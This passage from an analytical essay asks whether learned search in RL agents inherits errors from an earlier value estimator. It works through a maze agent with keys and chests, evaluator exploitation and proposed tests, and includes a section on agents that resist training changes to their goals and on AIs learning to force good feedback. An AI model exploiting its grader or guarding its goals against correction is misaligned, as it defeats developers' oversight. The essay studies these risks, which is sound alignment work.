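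It also helps if the candidates resemble the evaluator's training data. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers to GSM8K questions, and subtracted a penalty from an answer's score when the prediction was poor. When selecting from 512 answers, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Using the penalty alone gave 22.1% on BigBench-Hard, so picking the most typical answer worked better there than using the reward model at all. Such a penalty would help the maze agent less, because a key is a familiar object even when there are too many of them.

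A proposer that rarely suggests strange plans limits the damage further. If the errors of its proposals are normal with standard deviation σ, selection with a KL divergence of K from the proposer's distribution can raise the average error by at most σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues use this inequality to limit the gain in reward, but it also applies to errors. For the best of 100 plans, K is 3.6 and the limit is 2.7σ. The actual increase is 2.5σ when all plans are equally good.

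This protection disappears when the errors have heavy tails. With the 1/x² errors from before, a search could choose plans with errors above 1,000 in one of every thousand decisions. This would raise its average score by about 2 without improving true worth, and K would be only about 0.007, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two plans.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of such tails in the open reward models they tested. They also used an optimization method to look for text that one of these models would score highly. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model they used as a proposer would write it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A search that sampled from that language model would never find it. This safeguard weakens if training also adapts the proposer to the evaluator, as in TD-MPC2, because the proposer can then regularly produce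 plans that were once too unlikely to come up.

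## Whether an exploited error is a mistake or part of the goal

In a maze with many keys and one chest, the hypothetical agent follows a route that its estimator scores at 2.4, ends up with three keys and earns nothing. It has failed by the base objective. Whether it has failed by its own standards is less clear, and the sixth premise of the inheritance claim depends on the answer. If the agent took the keys because it misjudged how many chests they would open, it made a mistake, and better information should change what it does. But if its search selects whatever the estimator scores highly, the agent got what it was searching for, and no fact about chests gives it a reason to stop.

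Calling V an estimator suggests that the error is a mistake. Training fitted V's scores to the return, and an engineer who compares the two can see that the score for a spare key is too high. The agent doesn't make this comparison. Hubinger and colleagues define a search's objective as the criterion by which it selects, which here includes the excess score for keys, so under their definition the error is part of the goal. Taken strictly, though, that definition would also imply that someone who picks the restaurant they expect to enjoy most has their own expectations as their goal. Their goal is a good meal, so they would want to know that the chef has left.

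### Evaluation-child and value-child

Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, drew this distinction in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), an essay co-written with Garrett Baker. It criticizes AI systems in which one part proposes plans, another grades them, and the first aims only for high grades. In the main example, a mother wants her son to take school seriously and can give him either of two motivations. *Evaluation-child* wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. He has a mental model of her judgement and picks the plan it rates highest. *Value-child* wants to work hard and behave well.

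At first evaluation-child and value-child behave alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and that plans with more time near the teacher get slightly better ratings, so he starts to work a little less and spend more time near the teacher. If he became far more intelligent, he might discover that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard, together with a tilt of the head, makes his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to look for such a plan, because it involves no hard work.

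Turner later clarified that he does not object to every agent that uses a grader. A person uses a grader when he thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He would resemble evaluation-child only if his sole aim in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

Together with a sequel, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, the essay makes roughly this argument:

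1. An agent that selects plans only for high grades searches for anything that raises the grade, including the grader's errors.
2. If the agent can choose among a vast number of complex plans, some of them will get extremely high grades without achieving what the designers wanted. This is as true of simple aims, such as making diamonds, as of complicated ones.
3. Nobody will build a grader that withstands such a search by a capable agent.
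4. An agent can instead want the thing itself. It uses evaluations to choose between plans, but a high evaluation is not what it is trying to achieve.
5. If this agent can also think about its own thinking, its values influence which plans it considers next. It predicts that fooling its own judgement would get it less of what it values, so it avoids plans that would do so.
6. Such an agent therefore does not need an evaluator that is right about every possible plan.

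Turner was about 95% confident in the third premise, or about 90% if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent it grades.

Value-child can still make mistakes. One of Turner's correspondents suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but claimed that value-child runs into such errors by accident, whereas evaluation-child looks for them.

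Part of the argument relies on Turner's view, in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, that values are large collections of small influences on decisions. A person who values candy might have one influence that makes them grab candy when they see it, and another that sets "obtain candy" as a subgoal when they are hungry. Someone who lost a few of these influences would still like candy. Turner argues that such a collection need not produce any number that a search could maximize. An inherited value estimator does produce a number, and the selection loop picks the plan with the highest one, so this defence does not apply to it.

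### Whether wanting the thing itself avoids the problem

In the discussion of Turner's essays, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that value-child looks safe only because the story assumes that his mother gave him the right values. She might have produced an "almost-value-child", who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, trainers who want diamonds might reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds because they mistook them for real diamonds. The AI could then come to value pictures, and would pursue them as hard as evaluation-child pursues ratings.

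Turner answered that values can be somewhat wrong without causing disaster. If one student cares slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, both will probably do well at school. Shah replied that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, only good enough that the agent cannot exploit its errors.

Another participant argued that evaluation-child's design can fail in one more way. Designers must make the agent care about the grader's evaluations and also stop it from exploiting the grader's errors, whereas with value-child they only have to instil the right value. Shah did not think these were separate problems, because trainers who misjudge an agent's plans will reward the wrong ones and so instil the wrong values. If they can judge plans accurately, they already have a good grader. The two eventually agreed that neither design was obviously better, though they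 still leaned towards different ones.

Steven Byrnes, commenting on the sequel, argued that the conflict remains in Turner's preferred design but is missed when only the AI is described. Suppose a person wants diamonds and builds an AI that values diamonds as the AI understands them. If the two understandings differ, the AI may fill its factories with something the person would not call a diamond. To the person this is an exploited loophole, but to the AI it is an inventive way to make diamonds. Byrnes also thought that Turner's objection really applied to simple graders that never change, cannot consider whether a plan seems sketchy, and have to judge an enormous range of plans. A grader that averaged a billion learned patterns could lose a few and work much as before. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

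Shah and Byrnes are right that the distinction may offer a designer little comfort. If the designers want opened chests, an agent that wants keys is an almost-value-child, and in the maze with one chest it earns as little as an agent that wants high scores. But the distinction matters for predicting what the agent will do in other situations.

### What the selection loop is looking for

It is nearly true by definition that an agent carries out the plans it evaluates highly. Byrnes distinguished this from a much stronger claim that is easily confused with it, that the agent thinks about its own evaluator and plans to make it produce high scores. Byrnes compared such an agent to a hedonist.

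Suppose the maze contains a switch that damages the agent's estimator so that it outputs 100 from then on. The loop from the earlier example scores a route p by V(W(s, p)), applying the present estimator to the world model's predicted outcome. Pressing the switch brings no keys and opens no chests, so it scores 0 and the agent walks past. A different loop might predict what the estimator *will output* after each route and pick the route with the highest predicted output, so its agent would press the switch. The inheritance claim depends only on the loop that uses the present estimator, so it does not imply that the agent would try to corrupt its own evaluator.

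That does not turn the maze agent into value-child, because the loop still selects any outcome that the present estimator overrates. The difference between the two designs can be hard to find in an actual procedure. Turner's sequel includes preliminary pseudocode for an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with a plan to do nothing, predicts the consequences with a world model, and scores them with the agent's diamond value. It then repeatedly modifies the plan, keeping changes that lead to more predicted diamonds. Turner warns that the code leaves a lot out, but as written it improves V(W(s, p)) step by step, with diamonds in place of keys.

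A critic asked what change to this code would turn it into the kind of agent that Turner warns against. The reply was that the plan generator would have to be different. Past reinforcement has shaped the generator to suggest ways of making diamonds in an agent that wants diamonds, and ways of beating the grader in an agent that wants high grades. On this view, someone could inspect the evaluator and the loop without learning which agent it was.

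Even a well-behaved plan generator would do little to stop the agent from exploiting the error about spare keys. A generator shaped by the training mazes would suggest routes that pass through keys, so the agent can exploit it without looking for errors.

### Tests that separate the readings

The maze agent could have any of at least three goals: high scores from its estimator, keys, or opened chests. Collecting spare keys is a mistake only if the goal is to open chests. The table shows how an agent with each goal should respond to three tests, assuming it understands its situation.

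| Test | Goal: high scores | Goal: keys | Goal: opened chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show it that spare keys open nothing | Keeps collecting | Keeps collecting | Goes to the chest |
| Offer it a look at how many chests there are | Declines | Declines | Looks, if the look is cheap enough |
| Offer it painted keys that its estimator counts as real | Goes to them | Ignores them | Ignores them |

For the first test, an experimenter could add a display that shows how many chests remain and how many keys the agent can still use. The agent's parameters must stay frozen, because a change in behaviour after further training might reflect a new goal rather than a corrected mistake. The agent might also ignore the display because it cannot read it, so the experimenter should check that the agent uses the display for some other choice, such as which corridor to take to the last chest.

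The agent's response to new information counts only if the information is about what the keys are worth and the facts about how to reach them stay the same. If the agent learns that a wall blocks the third key, it will change its route whatever its goal is.

The second test is about whether the agent would pay to find out that its evaluator is wrong. Suppose the maze is equally likely to have plenty of chests or only one. With plenty, a route with three keys is worth 2.4. With only one, that route leaves no time to open the chest and is worth 0. Going straight to a chest is worth 1 in either case. An agent that wants opened chests and has to choose blindly expects 1.2 from the keys and 1 from the chest, so it goes for the keys. If it can look first, it expects

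0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.7.

If the error is a mistake, the agent should look first whenever the penalty for looking is less than 0.5. A loop that selects by the estimator's scores gives the three keys 2.4 in both kinds of maze. With a penalty of 0.1, looking first lowers that score to 2.3 and changes nothing else, so the loop never looks. An agent that does look might still do so out of habit, if looking around often preceded reward in training. Looking would be more convincing evidence of a mistake if the information came in an unfamiliar form and the agent's choice then depended on what it saw.

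The third test separates an agent that wants keys from one that wants high scores. The agent can enter a room with five keys painted on the wall, which the estimator counts as five keys in hand and scores at 4. The agent's world model correctly represents them as paint. A loop that selects by the score sends the agent into the room. An agent that wants keys stays out, but only if it can represent keys apart from the estimator's count. Turner's fifth premise also predicts that a reflective agent would avoid the room *because* it expects the paint to mislead it. An experimenter could check for this by offering two routes to a real key, one through the room and a slightly longer one around it.

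No one has run these tests on the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained in mazes with keys and chests. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which looks a lot like walking into the painted room. It kept trying even though it never gained a key that way, which is some evidence that keys themselves were not its goal. However, a network that had learned to move toward anything shaped like a key would do the same without any search, and a network without memory would have no record of its failed attempts.

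The tests would be easier to run on a language model. In the grids where gpt-oss-20b sometimes fetched a useless key, an experimenter could state in the prompt that there are no doors and see whether the detours stop. If they did, they were probably caused by a mistake about the key's usefulness. If they continued, getting the key might be one of the model's goals or only a routine, and the other tests would be needed.

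### What a second standard would require

A bare selection loop with a frozen evaluator always behaves like the agent that wants high scores. It can still be wrong about consequences. If the agent expects three keys and gets two, its estimator gives the actual outcome 1.6 instead of the predicted 2.4, so the plan went badly by its own standard. But it has no comparable way to detect that 0.8 is too much for a spare key, because the estimator still outputs 2.4 when time runs out and the agent has three useless keys.

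In his exchange with Turner, Shah argued that for any agent that does not reflect on its evaluator, asking whether the evaluator is mistaken is a type error, because nothing in the agent provides a truth to compare it with. The sixth premise is therefore correct for a bare loop, but in a limited sense. The excess score for keys is part of the criterion the agent uses to select, and nothing the agent could learn would count as correcting it. That is enough to predict that the agent will work around obstacles to reach more keys, but not enough to conclude that it cares about keys as opposed to scores, or that it would try to keep its evaluator free of errors.

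A reward predictor could supply a second standard. On the route with three keys, it would predict a total reward of 0, while the estimator gives 2.4. This conflict alone does not show which number is wrong. If the loop only adds the two together, predicted rewards may outweigh the estimator on long routes without the agent treating the estimator as mistaken. To treat it as mistaken, the agent would have to give the reward predictor priority and apply the correction to other routes and mazes. Go programs have something like this built in, since the result of a finished game overrides the network's estimate.

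One commenter on Turner's essays proposed that an agent has one method for estimating how good a plan will be and another for judging how good it was, much as someone can expect to like coffee and then find it disgusting. This would help the maze agent only if the second method counted opened chests. If the agent judged the past with the same estimator, it would still rate collecting its three keys as a success.

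Another proposal would let the agent judge its own way of searching. A reader of TurnTrout's essay pointed out that the agents it criticizes predict the results of carrying out a given plan, but never the results of generating plans by a given method. An agent that evaluated methods could predict that comparing every possible plan would turn up one that its evaluator overrates, and it would search less widely. In the earlier example with rare errors of 10, it should stop well before 1,000 plans. To work out when to stop, it would need to know how often its estimator overrates plans, which would require another source of information about what plans are worth.

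Another suggestion was that the agent could treat its evaluator as an attempt to approximate an ideal standard. One participant objected that people improve their judgement without knowing their own ideal standard. They look for patterns in past mistakes, including other people's, and try to resolve conflicts between their different ways of evaluating things. An agent with several imperfect evaluators might therefore manage by investigating when they disagree, provided they had not all learned from the same mazes.

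Any of this machinery would have to come from training, which does little to favor it as long as the estimator's errors barely hurt the agent's performance, as in the training mazes.

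## Whether later training replaces the inherited objective

Training usually continues long after a search first appears. The maze agent's loop might start with an estimator that scores every spare key at 0.8, and any of the millions of training steps that follow can change that score. The seventh premise of the inheritance claim is that further training leaves the estimator's scores, and the loop's dependence on them, roughly unchanged.

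### Training for prediction and training for choice

Training can adjust an evaluator inside a search in two ways. One is to keep fitting it to the return. After the agent carries out plan p and receives the return G, the plan's score moves part of the way toward G:

V(p) ← V(p) + η(G − V(p)),

where η is the learning rate. The other is to adjust the scores so that the loop chooses better. Suppose the loop picks each plan with a probability π(p) proportional to exp(βV(p)), where a larger β makes it take the top-scoring plan more reliably. If R(p) is the plan's true expected return and J is the agent's average return, then

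∂J/∂V(p) = βπ(p)(R(p) − J).

Following this gradient raises the scores of plans that do better than the agent's average and lowers the rest, whether or not the scores are accurate.

Training for prediction and training for choice can disagree about which plan should win. Suppose the estimator always gives an opened chest 1 and has one adjustable number, the score k for each key the agent holds. In 90% of mazes, the agent chooses between an empty corridor and a key that will bring a return of 0.8. In the other 10%, it chooses between a chest and two useless keys. Any k between 0 and 0.5 ranks the options correctly in both. But the best prediction of what the keys bring minimizes

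0.9(k − 0.8)² + 0.1(2k − 0)²,

which gives a k of about 0.55. Two keys then score 1.1, so the loop usually passes up the chest. Training for choice, with β at 10, settles on a k of about 0.38. Two keys then score 0.76 and the loop usually takes the chest, although 0.38 is the worse forecast overall.

Training for choice helps less when the loop strongly prefers the worse option. Suppose the estimator scores one option at 10 when it is worth 2, and correctly scores another at 5. With β at 1, the loop picks the better option less than 1% of the time, and the gradient on that option's score is only 0.02. Training for prediction works much faster in this case. With a learning rate of 0.2, trying the overrated option once lowers its score from 10 to 8.4.

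### Scores that guide a search without predicting returns

Research on automated planning has found the same divergence. *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (2023) argues that ranking states correctly matters more for search than estimating their costs precisely. Training evaluators to rank states worked better than training them to estimate cost on all eight problems tested. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) points to one reason. An evaluator can estimate the remaining cost perfectly for every state along a good plan and still misjudge the neighbouring states that the search has to reject.

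Even exact values may not be the best scores for a search with other weaknesses. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) studied agents that planned a limited number of steps ahead in small mazes with pits. For an agent that could examine every possibility within that limit, the exact values under the best possible play were ideal scores for the states where lookahead stopped. Another agent used Monte Carlo tree search with 100 sampled paths. Its early samples included many bad moves, which made good routes look worse than they were. With five steps of lookahead, this agent earned more using scores that the researchers had tuned by gradient to increase its actual reward than using the exact values.

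A limited agent can do better with a goal that looks unlike its designer's. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that searches three corridors for worms and can see a worm only when standing on it. They searched for the internal reward that would lead the bird to eat the most, and the best they found gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to taking actions it had not taken recently. With this reward, the bird ate about 0.075 worms per step. A bird rewarded only for eating ate almost none, fewer than one that moved at random.

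In another version, the bird could see the worm but plan only a few steps ahead. The bonus for novelty helped until the bird could look eight steps ahead, which was enough to find a worm from anywhere. After that, no internal reward could improve on the designer's own. A mismatch between a search's scores and the return therefore doesn't prove that an old estimator has survived, because training may have introduced the mismatch to compensate for a weakness in the search. Training may also remove the mismatch once the search improves.

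Training for prediction also requires choosing what to predict. Once a search can get an agent across a bridge that it used to fall off, returns from the old policy are out of date as targets. *Divide-and-Conquer Monte Carlo Tree Search For Goal-Directed Planning* (2020) reports that training on the returns of the plans that the search selected worked well, but training on the search's own estimate of each state's value produced drastically over-optimistic values. Those values moved toward what an unlimited search could achieve, which was more than the actual search could achieve with its limited budget.

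### Which errors the agent's own choices expose

An agent that learns from experience learns mostly about the options it takes. Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that repeating whatever has worked creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones. They called this the hot stove effect.

In the earlier example, an option worth 2 has a score of 10. As the agent keeps choosing it, the score falls to 8.4, 7.1, 6.1, 5.3 and then 4.6, which is below the rival's 5. The agent then switches to the rival and stops learning about the first option, so that score stays 2.6 too high. If another option is worth 8 but has a score of 4, the agent never tries it and loses 3 every time it chooses the rival instead. The agent also lost 3 each time it chose the overrated option over the rival, but it did so only five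 times.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) extends the argument to options that a learner tries less often but doesn't abandon. In its example, an option's payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner sees two payoffs, then takes ten more samples if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. The final average is −0.14 in expectation and falls below zero 59% of the time. This happens because ten new samples largely correct a lucky start, while one new sample corrects an unlucky start much less. The bias shrinks as the learner takes more samples.

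Later training partly offsets the optimizer's curse in a search, because the agent tests overrated plans first. After long training, many of the remaining errors should concern options that the agent underrates and seldom tries. Others should concern overrated options whose scores have stopped just below a better rival's. These errors can still matter. If the rival worth 5 disappears and the next best option is worth 3, the agent returns to the overrated option scored at 4.6 and needs five more tries to give it up. If the developers have frozen the agent's parameters by then, it never gives that option up.

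The score for spare keys is likely to survive because the training mazes rarely penalize it, and choosing keys more often doesn't change that.

Deliberate exploration weakens the asymmetry. Suppose that in 10% of its choices, the agent picks at random between the rival worth 5 and the neglected option worth 8. It then tries the neglected option in 5% of its choices. Two tries, which take about 40 choices on average, raise that option's score from 4 to 5.4, above the rival's. In simulations for *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, the bias was most prominent in learners that weighted recent payoffs heavily or nearly always took the top-scoring option. Denrell and March add that slower or less precise learning also reduces the bias, but makes learners stay longer with options that really are poor.

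Random moves are less useful when the neglected option is a long plan. If the agent moves at random 10% of the time and has four moves to choose from, the chance that exploration produces a particular sequence of five unusual moves is about one in 100 million. A search that looks far enough ahead and predicts rewards accurately can test such a plan in its world model instead.

### Experiments on goals learned early

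Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents with PPO in one or two stages of 3 million steps each. In each stage, they rewarded the agent for reaching one object, such as a red cross. They then put the agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. After a second stage, agents still valued the colour and shape of their first training object, even when the second had neither. When the first and second training objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second object's other feature gained much less than it otherwise would have.

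Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until the sum reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, every feature starts at 0, all are equally easy to learn, and the fixed level is 1. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 0.5 each. The agent then trains on a red ring, which already scores 0.5 because it is red. Training splits the missing 0.5 equally between the ring's two features, raising "red" to 0.75 and "ring" to 0.25, while "cross" stays at 0.5. The agent now values the red cross at 1.25 and the red ring, its current goal, at only 1.

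The order of the two stages mattered less than this example suggests. A version of the model that ignored the first stage fitted the agents' choices much worse, with an error of 0.204 versus 0.151 for the full model. A version that included both stages but ignored their order had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. Early goals therefore seem to persist mostly because values accumulate.

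Later training also did not push the agents in the analysis of persistence to give up their first goal. Their second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so a remaining attraction to crosses did not reduce their reward. In Brown and Young's model, placing an unrewarded cross in those mazes would lower the value of "cross". The maze experiment used small networks, with one training run per sequence of goals, and did not test whether the agents searched.

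*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tested what happens when later rewards oppose earlier learning. Simulated learners first learned from people to respect a constraint, then practised in a sandbox that rewarded only completing the task. Without replay of the earlier experience, networks broke the constraint more than 99% of the time within five sandbox exposures per situation. A network that kept replaying all its past experience broke it only 12% of the time after about 21 exposures. Replay that included returns from the old mazes would likewise keep supporting a high score for keys.

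In language models, too, the effect on earlier values depends on the later training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on example responses largely set the values a model expressed. Later training on people's preferences between responses barely changed those values when it used popular datasets, in which the preferred and rejected responses expressed similar values. When the researchers made the values in the two sets of responses differ more, preference training could override the earlier values. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that fine-tuning on helpfulness data lowered a model's scores for compassion toward animals below those of the base model, while fine-tuning on coding data made no significant difference. The study raises the possibility that the later training suppressed the compassion without destroying it.

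Whether a behaviour survives later training can also depend on when the model acquired it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which further fine-tuning quickly erased earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining was far more robust. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that learned evaluators can also retain biases from pretraining. The researchers traced differences in what reward models favour to the pretrained language models they were built from. These differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the preference data. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the inheritance claim because an evaluator kept its earlier biases, but no search was using its scores to choose plans.

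None of this supports the seventh premise in its strong form. Early goals often survive later training that doesn't oppose them, but in most experiments where later training clearly did, they gave way.

### Too little updating and too much

If training replaces an inherited objective, the replacement may be no better. Steven Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) discusses this problem for a future AI with a brain-like design. One learning algorithm updates the AI's knowledge of the world, and another updates its desires in response to reward. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes what a person knows, while enjoying a new activity changes what they want.

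As training continues, the AI's desires fit the reward function more closely, including its flaws. If human feedback is part of the reward, the AI may come to want to force people to give good feedback. Or suppose a bug in the maze program also gives a reward whenever the agent closes and reopens a chest. Enough training could eliminate the agent's attraction to spare keys and leave it standing at one chest, opening and closing it. The old value estimator would no longer determine the agent's goal, but the new goal would still not be what its designers wanted.

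Byrnes thinks it is too crude to prevent this by stopping all updates to the desires at a set time. That would work if the intended goal were simple and developed first, and the flaws of the reward function appeared only later, but he doubts that goals develop in this order. An AI might learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because getting caught leads directly to other people's annoyance.

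Stopping early would also leave the AI with desires that depend on what it happened to learn first, and perhaps even on the random numbers used to initialize its network. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with applying an old desire to new circumstances. A concept such as "human flourishing" is a set of associations that new technology could separate. A person who wonders whether some strange future counts as flourishing can consult their own moral reactions. Byrnes expects that an AI without human-like social instincts would extend the concept in ways people would find obviously wrong. One reader replied that current language models already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions acquired in training.

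Byrnes suggests that updating only in certain situations may work better than stopping updates entirely. He thinks that people learn compassion from being around others and don't unlearn it when they're alone. He also describes how selective updating can go wrong. In some people, expecting a spider to be frightening is enough to cause fear, and the fear then seems to confirm the expectation, so thousands of encounters with harmless spiders may not correct it. An ordinary value estimator is less vulnerable because it learns partly from rewards that it doesn't produce.

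His essay offers no solution to the overall dilemma. He associates goal misgeneralization with desires that fail to update, and the exploitation of flawed rewards with desires that update but get worse. The key-collecting agent is an example of the first problem. Further training could fix that problem but cause the second.

### Goals that change while the agent thinks

An agent's objective might also change without any updates to its parameters. In *Value Formation*, the search starts with a collection of goals that each apply in particular contexts, and the agent merges them by reasoning about what they are for. Suppose one heuristic keeps quantity X near a target, another does the same for Y, and together they keep a third quantity, Z, within a narrow range. The agent may conclude that controlling Z was their purpose. It then pursues Z directly and stops caring about X and Y, even in new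 circumstances where the three are no longer correlated.

Thane Ruthenis expects pressure on an agent to merge its goals, because an agent with many separate goals works against itself, takes longer to decide, and has little to guide it in unfamiliar surroundings. Ruthenis gives the example of a vain man who grew up liking expensive cars and silk pillows. After some reflection, the man decides that he really values high status, and he would now happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

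The result of later training can depend on the order in which goals become active. For example, someone who lives where spiders are rare may enjoy looking at pictures of spiders and reading about them, and conclude that they like spiders, even though one nearby would frighten them. If they then move somewhere with many spiders, they may decide that they like them from a distance, or suppress the fear because it conflicts with a liking they now consider their own. If all three reactions had been equally active from the start, the person might have ended up with a much weaker liking.

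Ruthenis suggests that a model with frozen parameters might avoid some of this dependence on order, because its original heuristics remain available and it can undo a bad merger and start again. The outcome would still be a proxy for the base objective. The agent can also misread its own heuristics or adopt a ready-made ideology as a shortcut.

A single value estimator gives this process less information, since it already combines everything into one number. An agent that could examine its estimator might still investigate why both keys and chests score highly. It could infer that keys matter only because they open chests, which would correct the error, or that it values collecting things in general, which would make the error worse. The bare selection loop from the maze example makes neither inference.

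### Whether an agent would protect its goals

A more capable agent might have a reason to resist changes to its objective. If it has goals about the distant future and expects training to change them, it can predict that its later self will do less to achieve the goals it has now, which is a bad outcome by its current standards. Byrnes compares such an agent to a man who is making steady progress on a years-long nuclear disarmament project. He refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he wants the project to succeed. The same reasoning would apply to an inherited objective, even one the designers consider an error.

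Byrnes treats this as a strong default with exceptions. An agent can have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek some changes, as people often do. Teenagers may dread becoming conservative in old age, yet many older people think their values have changed for the better. Byrnes concedes a cynical reading, that they are rationalizing a change they could not prevent. An agent may also want to keep its goals but be unable to.

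Besides a search with an inherited evaluator, the argument requires an agent that understands it is in training, predicts how training would change its goals, and cares about what happens afterwards. The maze agent's world model covers only the maze, and its search ends with the episode. Even if it could foresee later training, a discount factor of 0.999 would give a key 10,000 steps away less than 1/20,000 of the weight of a key collected now.

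If an agent did meet these conditions, the earlier arguments about correction would have different implications, because they assume that the agent keeps choosing whatever its evaluator overrates and so keeps producing evidence that the evaluator's scores are wrong. Ruthenis thinks that a sufficiently capable agent could influence which objective it ends up with after training. If so, the objective it held when it became that capable would matter more than the one its search started with.

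## Searches that get their objective from elsewhere, and what each account predicts

So far, the maze agent's search has had one fixed target, the estimator that formed before it. In a different learned search, another part of the network might supply a new goal each time the search runs. Which plans the search considers might matter more than how it scores them. Or the search might aim at the agent's own representation of what earns reward. These arrangements lead to different behaviour around spare keys and different responses to tampering with the agent.

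### A search that takes its goal as an input

In *What’s General-Purpose Search* (2022), John Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well by it. His main example is a colleague who, over two years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. The colleague had done few of these things before, but he managed them. In the notation used for the maze agent, such a search picks

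chosen route = argmax over p of U(W(s, p), g),

where g is the goal passed in and U measures how well an outcome meets it. The loop that ranks routes by V has no such input.

Wentworth expects training to favour this design because a search that accepts any goal can call itself. To open a chest, the agent needs a key, so the search runs again with "hold a key" as its goal, and perhaps once more with "get around this wall". One compact procedure can then replace many separate ones. Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that training does not select for inner search, replied that the essay had moved him substantially toward expecting it. He thought self-calling helped only networks that can run repeatedly, which ruled out the transformers then in use. That restriction matters less now that language models generate long chains of reasoning and use them as input.

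A search of this kind would handle keys correctly. Opening one chest takes one key, so the search would look for one key, and after the chest is open a second key would not help it reach any goal.

But something has to supply g, and *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes that developers do it. They would find the network's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, find the search, and set that concept as the goal of the outermost call. The search would still set its own subgoals. Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, though developers would still have to choose a good target.

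Without such surgery, the search gets its goal from another part of the network, which also learned from reward. In the discussion, Rohin Shah asked what the mesa-objective of such a search would be. If the goal-setting part was rewarded in training for passing on "hold a key" whenever a key was in view, the agent will collect keys as before. That part might also choose between goals by using the old estimator, which ranks three keys above an opened chest. The inheritance claim would then be true of the goal-setting part rather than the search.

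### When the proposals decide

Shah mainly doubted that the target of a search would matter much. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but in that case he wrote that "most of the action is in which plans were generated in the first place".

Suppose the maze agent has a faultless evaluator that counts opened chests, and a proposer whose suggestions reflect the training mazes. In the maze with many keys and one chest, 95% of the routes it suggests wander from key to key and never reach the chest. If the search considers ten routes, the chance that at least one of them opens the chest is

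1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

In the other 60% of cases the agent ends up with keys and no reward, although no part of it assigns value to keys. An engineer who inspected this search to find its mesa-objective would correctly identify "open chests" but still mispredict what the agent does.

With 100 suggestions the chance rises to 99.4%, so varying the number of suggestions can help distinguish a bad proposer from a bad evaluator. If key-collecting declines as the search considers more routes, the problem was the proposer. An agent that inherited the key-counting estimator would keep collecting keys however many routes it compared, because the estimator scores routes with more keys higher.

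### Changing the goal without changing the heuristic

Wentworth objected that Shah seemed to picture search as guess-and-check. A* uses its heuristic (the estimate h) to decide where to look, rather than listing whole routes and grading them. Shah answered that relying on a heuristic makes a search harder to retarget, since one has to replace the heuristic as well as the goal, and good heuristics are very specific to both the setting and the goal.

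An agent stands in the middle of a corridor, with a chest 50 cells to the east and another 50 cells to the west. It has always gone east, and its heuristic is the distance to the east chest. If the goal changes to the west chest but the heuristic stays the same, every cell on the way east has an f of 50, while the first cell to the west has an f of 1 + 51 = 52. A* therefore expands all 51 cells from the middle to the east end before it expands any to the west, and it needs 100 expansions to reach the goal. With the distance to the west chest as its heuristic, it would need 50.

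The old heuristic doesn't change the route that A* returns, at least in a maze where every move costs the same in both directions. A step of cost 1 can change the distance to the old chest by at most 1, which guarantees that A* finds the cheapest route to the new one. But the guarantee holds only if the search can finish. A retargeted search that had to stop after 50 expansions would still be exploring to the east, so it would still be acting on its old goal through the heuristic.

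Wentworth answered that a search can generate its heuristics. The best-understood method is *relaxation*, which drops some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem and uses that solution to guide the search for a solution to the original one. If the walls of a maze are ignored, the shortest path is a straight line, and its length is a usable heuristic for any pair of start and end points. This heuristic is also admissible, because removing constraints can never make the shortest route longer. Wentworth added that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a person with a crowded calendar benefits from looking for a free slot first, whether they are planning a shopping trip or a holiday.

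Relaxation matters for the inheritance claim because it produces a heuristic on the spot, with nothing carried over from an earlier estimator. The straight-line distance to a chest, for example, assigns no value to keys. The agent learns that it needs a key when it restores the rule that chests are locked.

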